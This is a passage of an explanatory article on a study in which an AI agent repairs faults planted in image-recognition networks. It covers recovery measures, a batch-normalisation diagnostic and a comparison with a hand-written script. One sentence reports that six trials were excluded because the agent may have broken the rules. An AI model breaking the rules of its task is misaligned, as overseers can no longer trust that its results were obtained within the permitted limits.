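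The requests also specified which answers should change, not which features the network should use. Suppose an engineer wants a network to stop using water to recognise mergansers. The photographs it already labels correctly contain no wrong answers for her to change, so she would have to supply photographs of mergansers on land or other birds on water. She would then have to check whether the edit changed the network's reliance on water or only its answers for images like hers.

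### Faults from moving a network to another system

Some faults arise after training. The program that supplies the images may reverse the order of the colour channels. A conversion tool may flip the filters or store the weights with their axes in the wrong order. The network still runs and gives plausible answers, so people may not notice the fault.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, planted such faults in three CNNs and a vision transformer, which between them covered classification, segmentation and object detection. In each of 183 trials, a Claude Opus 5.5 agent received the weights, a pool of images and at most 50 runs of the network. Except in the first round, it did not know whether there was a fault. The researchers measured the share of the lost performance that its edit restored:

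$$\text{recovery}=\frac{s_{\text{edited}}-s_{\text{faulty}}}{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{faulty}}}$$

If a fault lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% and an edit raises it to 78%, the edit has recovered 90% of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues counted an edit as a repair if it recovered at least 80%.

The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 without faults. Excluding six trials in which it may have broken the rules, it repaired 120 of 158. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 21 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate would run from 0% to about 16% even if the trials were independent. They were not independent, because they repeatedly used four public networks and a privately fine-tuned version of one of them.

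The agent's best clue came from batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales activations and stores the mean and variance they had during training. It compared the stored values with those it measured on the new images. For a layer $\ell$, one simple measure of the difference is

$$d_\ell=\operatorname*{median}_c\left|\ln\frac{\hat v_{\ell,c}}{v_{\ell,c}}\right|$$

where $v_{\ell,c}$ is the stored variance of channel $c$ and $\hat v_{\ell,c}$ the measured one. If the two agree, the logarithm is zero. If the measured variance is a quarter of the stored one, its absolute value is 1.39. The first layer where the measure jumps is a good place to look for the fault.

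The agent overlooked 12 faults, all in models without reliable stored statistics of this kind. Nine were in the vision transformer, which stores none, and three were in the object detector, whose stored values did not match its own activations. Li and colleagues also tested the agent with statistics from the undamaged transformer. It overlooked none of 12 faults and repaired eight, whereas without the statistics it overlooked four and repaired four.

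### Would a script do as well?

After the main rounds, Li and colleagues used what they had learned from the agent's solutions to write an ordinary script that tests for the kinds of fault they had planted. The script repaired 30 of the 48 faulted segmentation and detection models and the agent repaired 33, so engineers gain little from an agent once they know which faults to expect.

The researchers then planted five new kinds of fault in the segmentation network, three times each. The agent repaired all 15 models and the unchanged script repaired four:

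| New fault | Clue the agent used | Repaired by the script |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a layer multiplied by −1 | Mean activation was the negative of the stored one | 3 of 3 |
| Filters shifted by one position | The strongest weights were off-centre | 0 of 3 |
| Input channels in reverse order | Channels no longer matched the preceding layer | 0 of 3 |
| Pairs of classes exchanged | Final layer disagreed with a second output layer | 0 of 3 |
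| Two sets of normalisation values exchanged | Scaling weights were mostly negative | 1 of 3 |

Li and colleagues chose these faults because the script did not cover them, so the script was bound to do poorly. They point out that the script could repair all five kinds with five more tests. The agent's advantage is that nobody had to tell it what to test for. An engineer could use an agent to diagnose an unfamiliar fault once, then add a test for it to her script. If she still has the original model, she needs neither the agent nor the script, because comparing the two models' weights will usually expose a conversion error.

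The agent was less reliable when a model had two faults. In 12 trials on the vision transformer and the segmentation network, the model had both a flipped filter and a larger fault, a scrambled order of channels. The agent never found the flipped filter. It did better on a ResNet-50 with the same two faults, restoring nearly all the lost accuracy in two of three trials.

### Why a flipped filter is easier to undo than a cactus

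Flipping the edge filter with weights −1 and 1 gives 1 and −1. Where the image goes from dark to light, the response is now −9 instead of 9, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Flipping the filter again restores it exactly. If $\phi$ stands for the fault and $\theta'$ for the faulty weights, the repair for any fault that undoes itself in this way is

$$\Delta=\phi(\theta')-\theta'$$

For the edge filter, this is (−1, 1) − (1, −1) = (−2, 2). An agent or a script only has to identify the fault and the layer. A repair followed in 115 of the 124 trials in which the agent's diagnosis was correct.

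There is no such formula for a network that recognises gila woodpeckers by the cactus, because training produced that rule and there is no earlier, sound set of weights to restore. The agent would also lack its best clue, a mismatch between the stored means and variances and the ones it measures. The stored values come from training photographs with cacti, so they would match what it measured on similar photographs. Li and colleagues found that the agent could work without this clue. After they recalculated the stored values to hide the fault, it still repaired three models with flipped filters, because those filters had a different pattern from filters elsewhere in the network. That may not help here, because a filter that responds to a cactus need not look different from one that responds to a bird.

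The network may also lack the information needed to correct it. In the object detector, one planted fault erased some of the stored means and variances. The agent diagnosed it in all three trials but recovered only 0.59 to 0.72 of the lost performance, because it had to estimate the original values from new images. An edit can also make a network rely less on the cactus, but if the network never learned to tell a gila woodpecker from a hairy woodpecker, the engineer has to supply that knowledge with new photographs.

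Finally, Li and colleagues could compare every repair with the original network. An engineer who edits the cactus out of a network has no such original, so she needs to test the edit on unedited photographs of gila woodpeckers and other species, both with and without a cactus.
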